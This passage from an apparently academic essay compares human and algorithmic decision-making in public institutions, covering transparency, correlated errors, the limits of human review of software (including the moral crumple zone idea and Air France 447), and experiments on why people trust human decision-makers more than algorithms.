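The audit's method works equally well on humans and machines, which fits the idea of a common standard. The audit was possible because officers had to fill in a form after every stop, but it was published some fifteen years after the stops it covers, too late to prevent any unfair searches among them. An agency could audit software before using it, though it might not. A program that outsiders can't access is no easier for them to audit than a judge. SCHUFA, the German credit agency, wouldn't tell a borrower which factors went into her score.

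### Two reasons to ask more of algorithms

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue roughly that institutions should examine software more closely than human decision-making. They share Zerilli and colleagues' premise that decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible. Engineers can often set out a program's design and change it, which nobody can do with a brain. More transparency is therefore feasible for programs, and institutions should require it by default. People are also more responsible for machines they have designed than for what other adults decide.

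They describe two situations in which everyday reasons are not enough. One is a faulty design. In 2018 Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people. Its stabilising software relied heavily on one sensor, which malfunctioned and sent the wrong angle, so the software pushed the nose down. In Dennett's terms, the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. That is a good everyday explanation, but it would not have helped prevent the next crash, because it leaves out that a single broken sensor could bring down the plane.

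Human behaviour sometimes needs this kind of explanation too. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention patients whose neurological disorder makes them swear at people involuntarily, so that looking for their reasons would be misleading. They think the difference between humans and algorithms is one of feasibility, since an account of the brain's design is often unavailable.

Their other situation involves software that works properly but whose reasons nobody can put into words. Suppose a program recognises dogs in pictures from the colours of 1,200 pixels, and one of the quantities that decides the matter is

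x₁⁷ · x₄ · ∛x₅ / x₂³

where each x is the value of one pixel. This doesn't correspond to "it has four legs" or to anything else a person would say about a dog. Another program might produce a simplified account in plain words, but nobody could check whether that account matched what the first program was doing. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that for such systems, explanations of the design are all that is left.

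The aircraft example is convincing mainly about what investigators need. When faulty software flags a passenger, she needs to know what information led to the flag, while the agency's engineers need to know why the software went wrong. Zerilli and colleagues say that an explanation can satisfy one audience and fail another, so they could accept this point without changing much of their position. The argument about dogs and pixels is harder to apply to people. A formula like the one above would not make a lender's decision any more transparent to a refused borrower, just as a scan of the loan officer's brain would not.

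I think Hill makes a better objection in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. He grants that software may be as transparent as people, but argues that it is opaque in a different way. Human minds developed slowly and are much alike, so we have long experience of how they go wrong. Programs vary far more and change quickly. They may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for, and a plausible explanation could help hide the discrimination.

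The asylum figures seem to conflict with Hill's claim that human opacity is uniform, because two judges in the same building can differ enormously. Still, their possible errors have familiar causes, such as prejudice or a hardened attitude to applicants' stories, and lawyers know how to look for them. Hill accepts that the difference between humans and AI might disappear if there were a single kind of opaque AI that changed slowly and that people had observed for a long time. His double standard therefore depends on track record, so a program that has run unchanged for twenty years would need less scrutiny than a replacement the supplier installed last month.

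Zerilli and colleagues also consider the objection that nobody can punish a machine for its mistakes. They answer that people need the threat of punishment only because their motives can lead them astray, and machines have no such motives. Their answer overlooks the company that sells the program and the agency that saves money by using it, both of which may have reasons to ignore its mistakes.

### The same mistake every time

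An error rate also doesn't show how errors are distributed among people. Suppose an employer wrongly rejects 50 of 1,000 qualified applicants, an error rate of 5%. If the mistakes are random, every applicant runs a 5% risk. But suppose all the mistakes come from a rule that penalises gaps in employment, and the only applicants with gaps are 100 people who once stopped work to care for a parent. The error rate is still 5%, but half of those 100 people are wrongly rejected and the other 900 applicants run no risk.

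The difference grows when people apply elsewhere. If five employers make independent mistakes at this rate, the chance that all five wrongly reject the same person is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million, so almost everyone finds a job in the end. If all five use the same program with the same data, they all wrongly reject the same 50 people, and so would any other employer using that program.

Something similar could happen to the passenger with the sick father if she flies to see him every month, always booking late and paying cash. If officers wrongly searched a random 1% of travellers, she could expect to be searched about once every eight years, whereas a rule that flagged late bookings paid in cash would flag her on every trip.

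Zerilli and colleagues doubt that scale separates machines from people. A supreme court's ruling binds a whole country, and a few office-holders affect millions of lives. They say that greater influence raises the stakes, so a more influential decision-maker should meet a higher standard, whether human or machine. That seems right, though incomplete. The fifty rejected applicants would be no better off if the rule about gaps came from a personnel manual that all five employers had copied.

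Human mistakes are never quite independent either, since employers can share a prejudice and officials can shift together. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that US immigration judges denied 94% of asylum cases in June 2026. During fiscal years 2025 and 2026, 279 judges left, many of them fired by the Trump administration, which also appointed new ones. But new appointments don't explain the whole change. Of 130 judges who had decided cases throughout the period since 2021, three-quarters were denying a larger share than at the start, by 33 percentage points on average. Policies and caseloads changed as well, so the figures don't show how many of these denials were mistakes, but they do show that the decisions of hundreds of separate judges aren't necessarily independent.

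The harm from a shared program therefore depends on how many separate chances a person would otherwise get. Noise among employers helps a job applicant who can apply to another one, but noise among judges doesn't help an asylum seeker who can't choose her judge and may get only one hearing. A shared program therefore takes much more away from the job applicant. Coglianese and Lai point out that it does have one advantage over a shared prejudice, since correcting one program may be easier than retraining many officials. Applicants benefit only if somebody notices the error, which is harder when no employer makes a different decision to compare it with.

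### When the machine is better than the expert

Holding humans and algorithms to the same standard becomes less comfortable for humans as software improves. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested a diagnostic system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system or a doctor had to ask questions and order tests step by step. The system reached the right diagnosis in about 80% of the cases, while 21 practising physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists working without colleagues or reference books, so the gap in a real hospital would be smaller, and ordinary patients rarely have illnesses that puzzling.

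If a hospital has a system that diagnoses more accurately than its doctors, but won't use it until its diagnoses can be fully explained, while accepting a doctor's unexplained impression, the hospital is choosing to get more diagnoses wrong. Under the same standard, the doctor would have to show what her judgment adds. Whether doctors and software do better together is a separate question.

Zerilli and colleagues make an exception to the common standard. If AI became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, they think stricter rules for AI would probably be justified, because regulation should bring out the best the technology can do. This makes sense for accuracy, since a hospital shouldn't settle for a program that narrowly beats a tired doctor if a much better one is available. It makes less sense for explanations, where a stricter rule could prevent the hospital from using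 the better program.

All of this assumes that someone can tell which decisions were right. The diagnostic test had a known answer for every case, but asylum cases do not, because the authorities seldom learn what happened to the people they sent back. A program trained on past asylum decisions would also learn from judges who disagreed with one another. It could be more consistent than those judges, but it would be hard to show that its decisions were better.

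Airport searches fall somewhere in between, because officers find out whether the passengers they search are smuggling but not whether the ones they let through are. An authority could find out by also searching a small random sample of travellers, and then compare what the software and its officers would each have missed. If the software did better, people who hold this view would let it replace the officers' judgement about whom to search. They would tell the daughter who paid cash that the officers would have searched more innocent people than the software did, even though they would not have searched her.

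## The view that a human check is the wrong safeguard

An agency can use software and have a person approve the results, as the EU's passenger units do. Some critics think this protects the agency more than the people it judges. If a reviewer approved the match, the agency can tell the daughter who paid cash that a human considered her case, even if nobody in the reviewer's position could have noticed the mistake.

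Critics such as Ben Green distrust human sign-offs and would rather ask whether the agency should be using the software at all. Susienka also distrusts sign-offs, but she would replace them with a human who actually makes the decision.

### Why Green thinks review requirements backfire

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. Some forbid solely automated decisions, which gives an agency a reason to add a person just to comply. Others tell staff to use their discretion, or require their involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of these policies rely on people to provide oversight that they mostly can't provide.

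He bases this on experiments in which reviewers followed bad advice or rejected good advice. The job is also inherently difficult, because agencies usually bring in software they think outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. The staff may get worse at this over time. As the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out, people keep the skill they need for oversight by practising work the AI now does. A caseworker who has spent five years approving recommendations may struggle to assess a disputed claim from scratch.

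Still, a reviewer who is worse than the software on average can correct some of its mistakes if she has information that the software lacks, as the border officer does once he hears about the sick father. This is much harder for a reviewer who sees only the software's data.

Green next claims that a review requirement makes bad tools acceptable. If legislators worry that a tool will make too many mistakes, the agency can reassure them by promising that a person will check every output. The tool then goes into use, and if reviewers can't catch its mistakes, the problem remains. One of Green's examples is Austria's employment service, which used an algorithm to sort job-seekers by their predicted chances of finding work. When critics said it discriminated, the service could answer that its caseworkers had the final say. An op-ed Green co-wrote, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False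 Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), rejects even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote to such harms.

When something goes wrong, the person who approved the output is the obvious one to blame. Green also discusses Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the department kept the software. The detectives had been careless, but blaming them did not settle whether the police should have been using the software at all.

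Green concludes that if a tool is too unreliable to use without reviewers, and reviewers can't make it reliable, the agency shouldn't use it. These objections to human review don't imply that software should run unchecked.

### The pilots of Air France 447

Karen Yeung warns that reviewers can become "moral crumple zones," a term that Elish (2019) explains in *Moral Crumple Zones* by comparison with a car. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, a person who had little control over a failure may take the blame for it, which protects the technology.

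Her aviation case is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus that crashed on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot can't work without those readings, so it handed control to the pilots, and the plane switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, probably in panic, when he should have pushed it down. His colleague tried to correct this, but neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

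The stall warning then made things worse. The nose rose so steeply that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right move, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

The pilots made mistakes, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover. But the two junior pilots had done most of their flying in Airbuses, where pilots spend more time monitoring than flying. Airbus also knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this plane. The French investigators listed several causes, while American headlines focused on the pilots.

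Elish thinks the certification rules encouraged this. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even if people handle sudden takeovers badly. On Flight 447 the autopilot met that standard, so the human was the only part of the system that could officially have failed. She distinguishes a crumple zone from ordinary scapegoating because the division of responsibilities produces it even if nobody plans it.

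In May 2026, a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the 2009 crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The trade magazine Airways reports that the court thought the companies could have prevented the crash by dealing sooner with the icing and the pilots' inadequate training. So blame doesn't always stay with the person at the controls. But the conviction came almost 17 years after the crash, the fine was only €225,000 for each company, and both said they would appeal, as Newsday (2026) reports.

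A caseworker who approves a wrong accusation of fraud is in a similar position to the pilots. Her name is on the decision, but the file doesn't name whoever chose the software's threshold. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that such failures are often outside the human's control and that the law should avoid scapegoating the people involved. However, Elish expects crumple zones mainly after highly publicised accidents, and a stopped benefit rarely makes the news. The caseworker may be reprimanded, or the agency may never find out that she was wrong.

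Unfair blame wrongs the caseworker, and it also matters to claimants if it keeps a bad system running. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors on the destroyer USS John McCain. Because of a confusing display, the crew had not known which station was steering the ship. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers. It did decide to replace the touchscreens with physical controls, but only after surveying its crews.

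### What a benefits agency would have to change

Suppose a benefits agency buys software that flags claimants for suspected fraud, and a caseworker must approve each flag before payments stop. The software flags 10,000 people a year, 2,000 of whom are innocent.

Under most of the policies Green surveyed, the caseworker's approval would be enough. Under his own proposal, the agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for this purpose and that its caseworkers can do the checking it expects. If nobody had tested this, the agency would have to run an experiment. It might give caseworkers old claims with known answers and find that they catch only 30% of the wrong flags, in which case 1,400 innocent people would lose their benefits every year. The agency would have to publish that finding, and it could not adopt the software without democratic review and approval. The public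 might well refuse, which would be less likely if the rule only required a caseworker's signature.

One weakness of this proposal is that the agency that wants the software also writes the justification for it. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts much of Green's approach but would build distrust into it, as democracies do with elections and separate branches of government. An auditor who wants the developer to rehire him has a reason to be lenient, so Laux suggests rotating auditors. For the benefits agency, this might mean a new auditor every three years. Each new auditor would need time to learn how the software works, and Laux admits that rotation can reduce competence.

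Laux also suggests having groups make some decisions. A draft of the EU's AI Act required two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, but he thinks a pair is too small to improve accuracy and that the law should add a third person. Suppose each caseworker judges 80% of flags correctly, independently of the others. A single caseworker would wrongly approve one in five flags against innocent claimants, and a majority of three would wrongly approve about one in ten. If two caseworkers both had to approve a flag, they would wrongly approve one in 25, but they would miss 36% of flagged fraudsters. So a pair can be a good choice if the agency cares most about protecting innocent claimants. The gains shrink if all the caseworkers defer to the same software, because their mistakes are then no longer independent.

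Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether agencies should automate such decisions, but they criticize lawmakers for noticing something software does badly, adding a human who is supposed to do it better, and rarely saying what the human is for. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", from "men are better at, machines are better at". They list nine roles a human might play, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting dignity, taking responsibility, slowing the process down and keeping a job. Unless lawmakers state the role, nobody can tell whether the human is succeeding.

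In the benefits agency, a caseworker whose job is to correct errors needs the wage records behind each flag, time to phone the claimant, and the power to reject the flag. The agency can test her by adding known mistakes to her queue. If her job is to make the decision legitimate, she must understand why the software flagged the claimant and explain it to him. Her error rate is a poor measure of how well she does that. Crootof and colleagues warn that a human's explanation can make a decision appear more legitimate even when it is inaccurate, so the agency could fill this role badly without noticing.

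The caseworker is probably the wrong person to hold accountable. A senior official who can suspend the software has much more control over how many innocent people it flags. Making the caseworker answerable could also give her a reason to approve every flag rather than check it, if her managers will blame her for every fraudster she releases but hardly notice the innocent people she cuts off. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes regulation that would shift liability for harm from AI products away from the humans in the loop and towards those outside it.

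### The claimant whose payments stop today

An obvious objection to Green's proposal is that it examines the tool before anyone uses it, so it does little for a claimant whom the tool wrongly accuses two years later. A careful published study of the tool's error rate doesn't help her pay her rent. In the example, the caseworkers caught only 30% of the wrong flags, but that still spares 600 people a year. An agency that took Green's criticism as a reason to drop the review and keep the software would harm all of them. His argument doesn't support that, but a finance ministry might find it convenient to read it that way.

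Laux's proposal would help her more, because it includes appeals and the right to sue. But both usually come after the payments have stopped. The agency could reduce the harm by continuing to pay until it has heard her appeal, though it would also pay some fraudsters for longer.

Defenders of human review also reply that most bad reviewing comes from bad working conditions. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that to be effective, an overseer needs enough power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. An exhausted caseworker with no wage records and a daily quota lacks several of these, so her failure is little evidence of what a well-supported one could do. Green himself has blamed working conditions in part, and the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with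 algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him on overseers with tight schedules and many cases to review. Staff at the German passenger unit had up to about forty minutes per case and discarded 59% of cases, which shows that reviewers with some time don't simply approve everything.

Better conditions cost money, and agencies often buy software to save it. The reply about staffing is therefore much stronger for tools that pick out a few people than for tools that decide everyone's case. Spending forty minutes on each of the 10,000 flags would take about four full-time caseworkers. If the software instead decided all of, say, 500,000 claims a year and caseworkers spent as long checking each decision, the agency would need about 200, and the software would save very little work.

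Some front-line workers do correct errors. Green acknowledges that child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a risk tool's mistakes. Crootof and colleagues report an audit of fraud accusations by Michigan's unemployment agency, which found that 93% were wrong when software made them without human involvement and 44% were wrong when a person reviewed them. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but a gap that large suggests the reviewers helped. Still, this is the kind of result that worries Green, because the state settled a lawsuit by promising to involve a human in every finding of fraud, even though nearly half of the accusations reviewed by a person had been wrong.

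To find out whether the problem is review itself or its staffing, researchers would need to test software alone, people alone, and people reviewing the software on the same cases, with known answers. They would also have to vary the reviewers' time and information, and count both the wrong flags that reviewers catch and the correct ones they reject. If reviewers with enough time and a chance to question the claimant still approved most of the wrong flags, Green would be right that review is the wrong safeguard. If they caught most of the wrong flags, agencies should hire more reviewers.

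Such experiments can't test his claim that review requirements make bad tools acceptable, because whether it's true depends on what agencies would have done without the requirement. Some might have had to give up the tool, in which case the promise of human review harmed the people it was meant to protect. Others might have used the tool with nobody checking it, so even a mediocre reviewer was an improvement.

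## Why people accept unexplained decisions from humans more readily than from algorithms

A promise of human review can make a tool acceptable only if people care whether a human is involved, and in most experiments they do. They tend to rate a decision as fairer if they believe a person made it, even when they aren't told how the person reached it. They also demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. Whether institutions should respect this preference depends partly on why people have it.

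### The feeling of understanding a judge

Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) argue in *The Human Black-Box* that people accept unexplained decisions more readily from humans than from algorithms partly because they overestimate how well they understand human decision-making. They think people understand it little better than they understand an algorithm.

In three online experiments, each with about 400 people, half the participants answered a question about how a judge assesses a defendant's risk of reoffending, how a recruiter evaluates video interviews, or how a radiologist looks for disease in MRI scans. The other half answered the same question about an algorithm.

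Some participants rated how well they understood the process straight away, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), while others had to explain it in detail before rating their understanding. Psychologists use this explanation task to reveal the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to think they know how something works until they try to explain it. The table shows the average ratings.

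| | Human, rated straight away | Algorithm, rated straight away | Human, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Evaluating video interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Reading MRI scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People who answered straight away said they understood the judge far better than the algorithm, with a gap of 1.39 points between the ratings. Among those who had first tried to explain the decisions, the gap was only 0.19 points, and both ratings were about 3, below the midpoint of the scale. The gap fell from 1.52 to 0.33 for the radiologist and from 1.77 to 0.80 for the recruiter. The recruiter's may have shrunk less because many people have been through job interviews and know something about what recruiters look for.

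Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the illusion to *projection*. People who wonder how a judge assesses a defendant may imagine how they would do it, perhaps by looking at the defendant's record and considering whether he seems sorry, and assume that the judge does much the same. They are less likely to do this with an algorithm because they don't think it resembles them.

To test this, they told about half of another 400 participants that ordinary people find it easy to assess the risk of reoffending and are good at it, and told the rest that ordinary people find it very difficult and are bad at it. Neither message mentioned judges. Yet participants told the task was easy rated their understanding of the judge at 4.64 and of the algorithm at 3.96, while those told it was difficult rated them at 3.76 and 3.99. Lowering people's confidence in their own judgement removed the judge's lead before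 anyone had tried to explain anything. If the messages had only made the task seem easier or harder to understand, the algorithm's rating should have changed too, but it hardly did.

In another experiment, some participants first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist or an algorithm. Bonezzi and colleagues measured the illusion by how far people's ratings fell after they tried to explain the diagnosis. Thinking about the differences reduced that fall from 1.06 points to 0.36 for the radiologist. It had no significant effect for the algorithm, presumably because people hadn't thought of it as similar to themselves.

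People seem more willing to use a decision-maker they feel they understand. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments, some about diagnosing skin cancer, with 2,699 people. Participants overrated their understanding of human doctors and were more willing to use a doctor than an algorithm. Brief explanations of how each would reach a diagnosis closed this gap in willingness in one experiment and roughly halved it in another.

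They also placed search adverts, shown 14,013 times, for a real skin-cancer app. One advert stated only that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous, and 3.29% of the people who saw it clicked. The other added that the algorithm compares the shape, size and colour of moles with those of cancerous ones, and 6.36% clicked.

That sentence had a large effect even though it told people very little. Nobody could explain the algorithm after reading it, so their feeling of understanding may have been as unfounded as the one people have about doctors. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people can feel they understand an algorithm merely because they believe an explanation is available, even if they never read it. They may then rely on the algorithm without good reason.

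Trust in human experts may also have a better basis than projection. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, points out that becoming a judge takes many years of competition, so people may take a judge's career as evidence that her methods are sound, even without knowing what they are. People could trust an algorithm in the same way if it had a good record. Trust based on a judge's career could explain why people accept her unexplained decisions, but not why they think they know how she made them.

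### What people want besides understanding

People might prefer humans simply because they expect algorithms to make more mistakes. To test this, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 Americans the same ten loan applicants. Participants saw a prediction of whether each applicant would repay, then learned what had happened. About half read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and the others read that a statistical model had. Four of the ten predictions were wrong for both groups.

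Although the predictions were equally accurate, participants rated the model as less accurate, less fair and less understandable than the analyst, and were less keen for their own bank to use it. The differences were modest, at roughly a quarter to a half of a standard deviation. But the experiment also varied who the mistakes affected. In one version the mistakes affected men and women equally, and in another all four affected women who did repay. Participants rated the even-handed model about the same as the analyst biased against women.

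Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, asked people how accurate they expected each kind of decision-maker to be. Their 1,598 American participants read about police searches in part of a city, school admissions, and the placement of refugees in towns. Each participant was shown one of four procedures and rated its fairness and expected accuracy from 1 to 7.

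| Procedure | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A human analyses the case and decides | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| An algorithm advises, and a human always analyses the case too | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human usually relies on the algorithm alone, and sometimes analyses the case | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm decides, and no human can override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Participants liked the combination of an algorithm and a careful human best, largely because they expected it to be the most accurate. They considered an algorithm alone less fair than a human alone, even though they expected the two to be about equally accurate. Adjusting for expected accuracy barely changed this difference, so most of the dislike of full automation must have another cause. The dislike was mild, since even the algorithm scored above the midpoint of 4.

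Some people may feel that an algorithm reduces them to numbers. Newman and colleagues (2020), as reported in Chugunova and Luhan's *Ruled by robots* (2022), found that people considered AI decisions about promotion and performance reductionist. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *For Patients to Trust Medical AI, They Need to Understand It* reports that patients similarly believe medical AI neglects their unique needs, and that they can't hold it accountable for mistakes. The objection to being reduced to numbers is sometimes correct, and it doesn't depend on an illusion about how humans think. For example, software may flag a passenger for paying cash when it has no record of her father's illness.

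People may also want a decision-maker who can depart from the rules. In a laboratory experiment, pairs of students earned money by moving sliders on a screen, and the computer doubled one partner's earnings at random. Each pair's earnings then went into a pot for someone to divide. Other participants had already proposed rules for dividing it, such as equal shares, and the computer had drawn one without telling the pair which.

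Each worker could pay ten cents to choose whether a human or a computer would apply the rule. The computer would only apply it, whereas the human could look at what each partner had earned and switch to a different rule. Of 60 workers, 55% paid for the human, 18% paid for the computer, and the rest paid for neither.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with new participants and a human who would lose his entire ten-euro fee if he switched. Only 14% of 58 workers paid for the human, while 19% paid for the computer and two-thirds paid for neither. So the first group seems to have wanted the human's freedom to respond to their case, rather than a human who could only apply the rule.

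The participants were small groups of students at a technical university, but the result fits the argument that people want someone who could relent. It also suggests that people may overestimate how often anyone will relent. Only four of the 20 people who could switch rules for free did so, and all four went back to the rule they had proposed at the start, so they were probably applying a principle they already favoured more than showing mercy to a particular worker.

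### Reasons count for more than a signature

If people dislike automated decisions partly because they don't know the reasons for them, explaining those decisions should help. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested this with a sample of 4,250 people that matched the German population in age, gender and education. Participants read official letters about a refugee's request to move closer to his sister, a mother's application for a bilingual daycare place, and a student's application for a master's degree. Some letters were signed by an official, while others stated that the decision was fully automated.

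The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, some participants read only that there was no place for the child. Others also read that the decision followed "the applicable regulations", or read the general criteria. The most detailed letters explained that the centres the mother had chosen were full, or that she could have got a place if she had considered centres farther away.

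When given no reasons, participants rated the automated decisions about 0.58 points less fair than the human ones on a seven-point scale. Individual reasons raised the ratings of both, but raised the automated ones more, which narrowed the gap to about 0.2 points. An automated decision with an individual reason scored about 0.6 points higher than a human decision with none.

However, participants didn't always distinguish good reasons from empty ones. The phrase about applicable regulations gives an applicant no information, since officials have to follow the regulations anyway, but it raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points. In the university case, participants rated this phrase as fair as an individual reason when a human had signed the letter, but rated the individual reason higher when the decision was automated. People seem more willing to accept an empty reason from a human than from an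 algorithm, at least in this case.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, compared explanations with other safeguards. Their 267 participants read about Kim, whose bank had used an algorithm to refuse a loan. The versions varied in whether the bank explained the refusal, had a human expert oversee the process, and let Kim contest the decision. Explanations improved participants' opinion of the information Kim had received, and a right to contest improved their opinion of the procedure. Oversight by a human expert had no detectable effect on how fair they considered the procedure.

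In a further analysis, the expert seemed to make participants slightly more doubtful that the process was consistent and unbiased. But in their written comments, participants still asked for more human involvement, including those whose version already had an overseer. Even when Kim had the right to contest the decision, participants' average rating of Kim's voice in the process stayed on the negative side of the scale.

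These results are compatible with Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's finding that even a process in which an official only sometimes looks at cases scores 0.2 points higher than a fully automated one. An experiment with 267 people would probably miss an effect that small. Together, the two studies suggest that limited human involvement makes people think a little better of an automated decision, while an explanation or a right to contest improves their opinion considerably more.

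### When people prefer the machine

People don't always choose a human decision-maker over an algorithm. Chugunova and Luhan had participants earn tokens through luck, effort and talent, then paired them and asked who should redistribute each pair's earnings. They could choose another participant or an algorithm that applied what several hundred survey respondents had considered fair. They chose the algorithm about 63% of the time.

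The researchers wondered whether people were trying to avoid a biased human, so in one version the human learned whether each participant preferred a painting by Klee or one by Kandinsky. This made no difference to participants' choices, but a preference between two paintings is a weak basis for prejudice.

After seeing the results, participants judged the human and algorithmic decisions equally fair but were slightly more satisfied with the human ones. Chugunova and Luhan think this may be partly because the algorithm was inconsistent. When one partner had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, the algorithm left the tokens as they were about 76% of the time and split them equally about 22% of the time, in line with the survey answers. Participants reacted badly to decisions that didn't fit any principle of fairness.

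The students in the sliders experiment were also dividing money, yet they preferred the human by three to one. The two experiments offered different algorithms. The students chose between a person who could consider the workers' earnings and a computer that would apply an undisclosed rule. In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, the choice was between a single stranger and an algorithm that reflected the views of hundreds of people. The question of whether people generally prefer humans or algorithms may therefore have no useful answer.

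Perceived fairness also depends on the task. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a study by Nagtegaal in which public employees considered humans fairer for complex tasks and algorithms fairer for simple ones. In another study they cite, students rated an algorithm fairer than a committee for university admissions.

In *Perceptions and Affective Responses to Alternative Risk-Based Airport Security*, Nguyen and John (2017) asked Americans to compare an airline that screens everyone thoroughly with one that selects some passengers for additional checks. Some of the 527 people in the final sample read that a human selected the passengers, and others read that a computer did. This made no difference to how fair or safe they thought the selection was, or to how they expected to feel if selected. The test was weak, though, because the descriptions differed by only one word.

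People thought it fairer to select passengers at random than by behaviour or by characteristics such as sex, age and nationality, and they expected to feel less bad about being selected at random. Random selection gives a passenger no reason that relates to her, so people don't always need such a reason to consider a decision fair. They may mind being singled out more than they mind not having a reason.

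People who expect prejudice from officials have a reason to prefer a machine. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach report that Miller and Keiser asked Black participants whether they would rather have a police officer or automatic red-light cameras enforce traffic rules. The participants preferred the cameras when a picture suggested that the city's police force had too few Black officers.

An online study of hiring separated what people think is fair from what they hope will benefit them. Participants thought an AI system would be more impartial than a human resources manager, but 77% chose the manager to decide on their own application. They also thought the manager would give them a better chance of getting the job. One said a machine wouldn't take their charm into account.

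In a follow-up, 369 people chose between a human decision-maker they knew was biased and an impartial AI system. When the bias was in their favour, 63% chose the human, compared with 19% when it was against them and 37% when they didn't know its direction. So the preference for humans comes at least partly from wanting to be favoured.

### Whether everyday use has changed attitudes

Most of these experiments took place before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Participants judged a "computer algorithm" or a "statistical model", which many of them had probably never knowingly used. People who now ask a chatbot for advice every day might feel differently.

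Newer medical research suggests that people who think better of AI may still want a human involved. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* describes experiments in which participants couldn't effectively tell AI answers to medical questions from doctors' answers. According to Digital Health Insights, medical experts and other people tended to rate the AI answers as more complete and accurate, but still preferred to have a human physician involved in their care. Doubts about accuracy are therefore unlikely to explain that preference.

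This evidence doesn't show whether the preference is growing or shrinking. Henning and Langenbach still found a gap between human and automated decisions in 2024, but comparing it with earlier gaps would be misleading because the countries, decisions and questions differed. To measure a change, researchers would have to put the same cases to similar groups of people several years apart and record how often those people use AI.

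According to the theory of projection, people project their own thinking onto whatever seems similar to them. If so, they should do it more with a chatbot that talks like a person than with a statistical model. Everyday use of chatbots could then make people more willing to accept unexplained decisions from machines, without improving their understanding of how the machines work. Repeating the judge experiment with a chatbot would test this.

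### Whether the preference is a reason to keep humans

Suppose an airport's software and its officers would wrongly search the same number of people, and most passengers would rather have an officer choose whom to search. One practical reason to keep the officers is that passengers who consider a search fair may answer questions more openly. The psychologist Tom Tyler has linked people's sense that a procedure is fair to their willingness to obey the law and cooperate with the authorities. Their cooperation is a benefit even if their preference for officers is based on an illusion.

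The experiments give this argument only limited support, because most of them measured opinions about imaginary cases rather than cooperation. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found a quarter-point difference between a human alone and an algorithm alone, which seems unlikely to turn many passengers against the authorities. Where researchers have measured behaviour, the machine has sometimes done better. Chugunova and Luhan describe a field experiment in an Alibaba warehouse, where either a manager or a computer terminal gave workers their lists of goods to collect. Workers who got their lists from the computer considered them fairer and worked almost 20% more efficiently.

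Given the warehouse findings, an authority can't assume that passengers would cooperate less with a machine. The findings don't show that passengers would cooperate more, because collecting goods is very different from having an officer open one's suitcase. An authority that wants acceptance would probably do better to start by giving individual reasons, which raised ratings by more than a human signature did and may cost less than extra officers. This is harder at an airport than in a daycare office, because detailed reasons could help smugglers.

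Hermstrüwer and Langenbach add that a democratic government should respond in some way to what citizens want from its procedures. On this view, citizens' wish for a human decision counts even if it doesn't affect their behaviour. Citizens don't have to prove that humans decide better, just as a town doesn't have to prove that a staffed library is more efficient than an unstaffed one.

One objection is that people's wishes count for less when they rest on a mistake. If passengers want officers because they wrongly think they know how officers choose, keeping the officers won't give them that understanding. As Young reports, Bonezzi and colleagues warn that it may harm society to hold accurate algorithms to a higher standard than less accurate humans whom people only imagine they understand.

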